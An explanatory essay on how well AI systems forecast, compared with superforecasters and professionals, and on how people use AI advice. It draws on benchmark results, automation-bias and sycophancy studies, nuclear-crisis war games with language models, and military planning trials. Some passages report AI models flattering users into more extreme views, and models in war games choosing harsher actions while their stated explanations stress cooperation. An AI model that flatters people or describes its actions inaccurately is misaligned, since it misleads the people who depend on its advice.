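ForecastBench first adjusts each Brier score, where lower is better, for the difficulty of the questions. It then converts the result to an index:

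Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

where *B* is the adjusted Brier score. The index figures in the table come from Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |
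| General AI models without special tuning | Just over 61 | 0.15 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each event in a series, all of which happened, would score 68.9. Even superforecasters are therefore closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and uses one model to combine forecasts from several others. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

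"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest advantage for either side.

### A baseline from 2024 and a visible market price

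Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human competitors "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but nobody disputes that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the AI systems have since answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

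The superforecasters also worked under poor conditions, answering many questions in little time and mostly alone. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, about eight of them answered each question, while the company normally assigns at least sixteen, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. Teams did better than individuals in Tetlock's earlier experiments, so ForecastBench probably understates what a well-organised human group can do. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and in October Harford wrote that it was still gathering human forecasts.

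Another objection is that AI models may be copying market prices. On each market question, forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their answer is due. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, so it was probably copying them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines how much forecasters added to the market price they saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi, the two that came closest to showing skill beyond the market's. Both had seen the price, so access to it did not favour either one.

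This matters more for planners, who will seldom have a market price to start from. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 on market questions when given the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. These models had no access to current news, and a specialised system that searches for evidence might lose much less without the price. Still, no market gives odds on whether a vaccine candidate will pass next week's animal test, and a secret programme could not put its questions to one.

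Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are as novel as they seem. One of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, a question a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. The company says its clients ask about emerging risks and unfamiliar political situations, where data are scarce.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions in the same season. Ten professional forecasters have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other. The bots answer in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combines each team's answers.

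For a question that resolves as "yes", the bots' score is

100 × ln(*b*/*h*)

where *b* is the bots' probability and *h* is the professionals'. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table turns the average score back into a ratio.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
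| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

In the spring, Metaculus compared human and AI forecasts on 99 shared questions, and the gap was too small to rule out chance. Wilson (2026) published the summer results on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and they were closer still (p = 0.935). These results are better evidence of near-equality than ForecastBench's, because the human forecasts were new and the forecasters could work together.

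The professionals kept a small lead over the bots as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that competed.

In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best. A planner who averages advice from dozens of AI systems could therefore do worse than one who tracks each system's accuracy and consults only the most accurate.

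### Cheap forecasts and harder questions

AI forecasts are quick and cheap. In July 2026, the writer Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten). It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, citing 212 sources, and the forecast cost $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The three estimates were close, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right.

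At that price, the vaccine team could get a forecast for two options at each of its twenty judgments for $320. The forecasts would take a little over three hours if the system made them one after another. Human superforecasters would probably need weeks and charge thousands of dollars.

A team choosing between two options needs conditional forecasts, predictions of what will happen if it takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In November, experts at the institute, who were preparing a new test, thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

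Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether the action causes the result. Alexander suggests that AI could address this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which no human team would attempt, but an AI could forecast them all. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

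Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This weakness matters to planners directing AI tasks, who need to know what the next model will be able to do and what rivals' models will do.

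### Do people forecast better with an AI assistant?

A good forecast helps planners only if it improves their beliefs. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving 991 people an AI assistant to consult while answering forecasting questions. Those with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. An assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped about as much as one instructed to forecast well. People may have benefited from the facts the assistant supplied or from having to discuss the question.

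In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

Two of the experiments show how the result depended on who was better to begin with.

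| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. In the review task, they were barely better than chance, and when they overruled the AI, they were likely to make the result worse. The same pattern held across the experiments. Combinations of people and AI also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creative work.

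These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most current AI systems existed. Better AI could make the problem worse. If an AI forecasts more accurately than the planner, a planner who adjusts its forecasts by intuition will usually make them less accurate. But the planner may have information the AI lacks, such as what a minister said in private. The planner also still has to decide which outcome is worth pursuing.

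Later medical experiments had similar results. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors by Ethan Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 barely changed diagnostic scores (76% with it, 74% without). The AI alone did far better than either group. In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave descriptions of illnesses to 1,298 members of the public. AI models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Many users described the case incompletely or missed the right answer among several suggestions.

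A different arrangement worked better in clinics in Nairobi, where an AI reviewed clinicians' decisions and interrupted only if it saw a possible mistake. In a study of almost 40,000 patient visits, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with this help made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though the study did not detect a difference in how patients fared. The vaccine team could do the same by deciding first and then having an AI look for errors, which would help the team catch a larger share of its mistakes.

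### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

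Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A more accurate AI adviser can make a programme less safe if the team checks less carefully. Suppose a team makes 90% of its decisions correctly and catches 80% of its errors. It has about a 67% chance of getting through twenty decisions without missing an error. If an AI adviser raises the share of correct decisions to 95%, but the team now catches only 40% of errors, the chance falls to about 54%. These figures are illustrative, but a team could measure its own catch rate by occasionally inserting a known error into the advice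 and recording whether anyone notices.

Advice can also mislead by being too agreeable. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots. After short conversations with flattering chatbots, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and tended to see them as unbiased. Officials who are already overconfident would probably choose flattering chatbots too, and become more overconfident as a result.

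People also reject good advice when it threatens their plans. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his movement was spending heavily to promote. They put it at 1% and 2.2%. According to Astral Codex Ten, he decided that the question lay outside what such systems are good at. He may be right, but he noticed that he had dismissed the forecasters "the first time they really challenge my worldview". Before asking for a forecast, a planner could guard against this by writing down what answer would change the plan.

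Harford also worries that people who only read a forecast miss the thinking that goes into making one. Working through scenarios brings experts and decision-makers together, and Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A team that has argued about why a trial might fail will also be better prepared if it does. The team could keep much of this benefit by making its own forecasts before seeing the AI's.

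### AI models in nuclear crises

Forecasting questions rarely involve an opponent who reacts to the forecaster. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested AI models in games where the opponent does react. Three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

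| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It was restrained in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them, but it used them in every game with one. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it was a cautious adviser. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

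In all 21 games, no model used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession these models might never have suggested. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models sometimes identified a danger and then discounted it. In one game, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but it predicted only a threat on the turn when the opponent struck.

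Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better or whether they would follow such advice. Every game had a winner, which may have encouraged aggression. Each move also had a small chance of an accident that made it more extreme than the player intended. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear option it had chosen.

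In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two often chose similar general strategies, but Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was described. When the researchers told a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, its choices did not change significantly, so it would be a poor guide to how a particular opponent will behave.

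*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, including a dispute over Greenland and a trade war. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have agreed about 17–33% of the time. The students' choices were not necessarily right, but the models could not substitute for the students as a crisis developed.

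All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, while their explanations emphasised stability and cooperation. A planner who reads only the explanation could therefore miss how forceful the recommended action is.

### Making an adviser less aggressive

Simple instructions can change this behaviour. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day simulation in which a small model played eight countries. They scored each country's actions from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

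| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask it to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its answers almost free of randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, reducing the score by 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that never escalated would score well even if it gave up all of them.

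Each instruction added fewer than fifty words to a prompt of about 1,800. If so few words can make an AI adviser much more peaceful, other words could probably make it more warlike, and the official who writes them may not realise how much they determine the answer. A team could ask the same question with differently worded instructions and treat any disagreement between the answers as a sign that the advice depends on the wording.

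### Military plans in seconds

In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force described a US Air Force trial in which software produced ten possible courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software was about 400 times faster per plan, but not all its plans were workable.

In a later experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. The improvement is large, but the tasks were narrow, and officers could judge whether a plan would work. The Air Force did not test whether the system could choose the aim of a war.

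Someone still has to check the plans. If 3% are faulty, a batch of ten has a 26% chance of containing at least one faulty plan. An officer who spends two minutes on each will need 20 minutes for the batch, longer than people took to write three plans themselves. The officer could check only the most promising plan, but would then have to trust the software's ranking.

### Scenarios about 2030

Planners also need to imagine possibilities that nobody has yet turned into a forecasting question. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes three tools to help with this in *Design sketches* (2026).

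The first would turn a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones and forecast each of them, sparing planners much of the work of writing good questions. With the second, a user would describe a situation and a proposed action, and AI models would simulate hundreds of possible futures, playing the governments, companies and other participants. The third would analyse public information to suggest why a company or government had acted as it did.

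Forethought thinks basic versions of all three are already possible, but expects the scenario tool to be the hardest to trust. An AI "game master" would decide the outcome of each move, so its biases would affect every result, as a human facilitator's do in a role-play exercise. Running 500 simulations instead of five would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

Records of past results could expose such a bias, but they accumulate slowly. Telling an adviser who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes about thirty independent results. A forecaster who answers thirty questions about next month can supply them in a month. But a tool that describes the world of 2030 can't be checked until 2030, after the planner has acted, and even then its hundreds of simulations can be compared with only one actual outcome.

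Forethought suggests testing the tool on historical crises in the meantime. The model's training data must not include how those crises ended, which is difficult to ensure when the data contain history books. Researchers could train models only on text written before the crises, or they could compare the tool's near-term predictions with those of proven forecasters. Neither test would show whether the tool can correctly analyze an unprecedented situation.

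Forethought warns that people who trust these tools too much will make badly calibrated decisions, and recommends publishing records of where each tool performs well and badly. Until such records exist, the vaccine team could use a scenario tool to list ways its programme might fail and, for each failure, choose early signs that would appear within weeks. The team could then score forecasts of those signs before taking a step it cannot undo.
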